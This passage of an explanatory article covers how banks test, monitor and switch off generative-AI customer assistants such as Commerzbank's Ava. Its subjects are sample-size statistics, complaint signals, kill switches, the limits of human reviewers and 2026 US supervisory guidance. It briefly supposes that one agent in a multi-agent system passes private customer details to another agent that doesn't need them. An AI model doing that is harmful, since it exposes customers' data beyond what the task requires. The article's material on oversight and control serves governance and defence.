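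The team would also run many answers through toxicity detectors like those that protect customers after release. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would restrict a model that produces too much toxic text unless it has suitable filters. If the bank uses the same detector to filter and grade answers, it will flag almost none of the answers that passed the filter, even if they are toxic. At least some of the grading should come from people or a different kind of model.

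Finally, the team checks that the finished system behaves as it did during development and that the bank has a plan for monitoring it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think a bank's reputation is at greater risk when customers see the output directly, so such a system may need stricter controls.

*Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking*, by Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues, covers Ava, an avatar in the app of the German bank Commerzbank. They argue that classical validation is not enough for such a system because nobody can fully inspect the model. Their approach combines rigorous testing with risk scenarios, real-time monitoring and clear responsibilities, and checks for human oversight, fairness, transparency and reliability. They conclude that more risk remains when the system comes from an outside supplier.

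The risk that remains after testing depends on how many people use the system. In Horváth's *Interview with Christiane Vorspel, Commerzbank*, Vorspel said that Ava handles over 30,000 inquiries a month and resolves more than 70% of customers' concerns by itself. A test of 3,000 conversations that found no failures would equal about three days of this traffic, and would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, or 30 bad conversations a month. The 70% figure doesn't measure how many answers were acceptable, because a condescending reply can still resolve a customer's concern.

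Commerzbank introduced Ava gradually, which limits the harm from failures that testing missed. If a bank with Ava's current traffic first offered an assistant to 1% of its customers, the assistant would handle about 300 inquiries in the first month. If it handled all of them without a failure, the bank would know only that the failure rate was probably below 1%. But even a 1% failure rate would affect only about three of the 300 inquiries.

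Microsoft, which supplies the underlying technology, says Commerzbank is now developing Ava into a network of specialised agents. Earlier test results may not apply to the new system. For example, one agent could pass private details to another that doesn't need them, which could not happen with a single agent.

### What to watch after release

The simplest form of monitoring is to read a random sample of conversations. Suppose an assistant has 30,000 conversations a month and 30 of them are bad. If employees read 600 at random, they have only a 45% chance of seeing any of the bad ones. Random samples are still necessary because only they give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. To find more failures, the company can also review conversations in which a filter fired, the customer asked for a person, or someone gave the answer a bad rating.

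Complaints can show a sudden change. If a bank normally gets five complaints a week about its assistant's tone, chance alone will produce 12 or more only about once in three and a half years, so a week with that many is a good reason to investigate. A steady number doesn't rule out bias, though, since customers rarely notice it.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend a monitoring plan that sets measures, acceptable limits for each, and actions to take when results are poor. They also recommend repeating the tests periodically and after any change to the model, its data or the system around it. For a customer assistant, adding a sentence to the system prompt counts as such a change. A supplier may also change a model without announcing it, so a company can ask the model the same small set of questions every day and look for unusual answers.

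A quick re-test can detect only large changes. With 500 conversations, a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 2% would be obvious, because testers would expect ten failures instead of none or one. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 conversations with each version, by the formula used earlier for comparing refusal rates. A company can also give the new version to a small share of customers first and keep the old one ready in case it needs to switch back.

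### The power to switch it off

Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on it, including at night and at weekends. DPD was able to switch off the AI part of its chat and keep the rest running. A company can also block a single subject, return to the previous version or temporarily limit the assistant to approved replies.

Breeden expects companies to hesitate, because switching off a system without a replacement is expensive. If Ava resolves 21,000 inquiries a month and an employee needs five minutes for each, replacing it would take 1,750 hours of work a month, or about 12 full-time employees. Breeden therefore wants companies to decide in advance which results will trigger a shutdown, and to have trained staff or another model ready to take over. The backup model should always handle a small share of real conversations, so the company knows it works.

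One confirmed case of the model showing a customer someone else's account could be enough for a bank to switch off the model's access to account records, while a slight increase in cheeky remarks might only justify going back to the previous system prompt.

### Can people watch for rare failures?

Many companies plan to have employees oversee their AI systems. Breeden calls relying on this a great fallacy, citing research on human attention. People who monitor a reliable system for a long time become worse at noticing errors. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, as studies of airport security screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts found. Those who have seen a machine be right repeatedly tend to stop checking it carefully.

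At a failure rate of 0.1%, an employee would read 999 acceptable conversations for each bad one, so the argument is plausible for chatbots too. But the screeners and inspectors were searching images and objects. Their miss rates may not apply to a bank's reviewers, who read conversations and can take their time because the chats are already over.

Breeden suggests having a model screen a sample of conversations and send only the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Bad answers then make up a larger share of what the reviewers read, about one in 13 with the filter from the earlier example. But nobody sees the failures that the model misses, so employees should also read some conversations it didn't flag. If they don't know which ones it flagged, they can't simply agree with it.

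Companies can also help reviewers stay alert. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, and a bank could plant bad answers among the chats its employees review. Reviewers would then see failures more often, and the bank could measure how many they miss. Shorter shifts and regular breaks should also help.

### What US bank supervisors expect

From 2011, US banks validated their models under SR 11-7, the guidance that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used as their framework. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not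 criticise a bank for departing from it.

The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned, and by early December there was no sign that the agencies had published it.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* defends the decision to stop applying the old rules to language models, arguing that the rules did not fit and slowed careful use. But it warns that putting nothing in their place is dangerous, since examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) likewise argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

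By June, bank examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described questions about Chinese technology, cyber defence and control over autonomous systems, not about rude or biased answers. The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions and risk levels for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

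The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots. It lists customer service among the uses that examiners may look at, and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology.

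Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that distinguishes between people who approve an output before anyone uses it and people who monitor a system and can intervene. A live chat usually allows only the second kind of oversight. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and banks may test in advance how they would suspend a system. The framework creates no new requirements, so it doesn't oblige a bank to run any particular number of test conversations before release.
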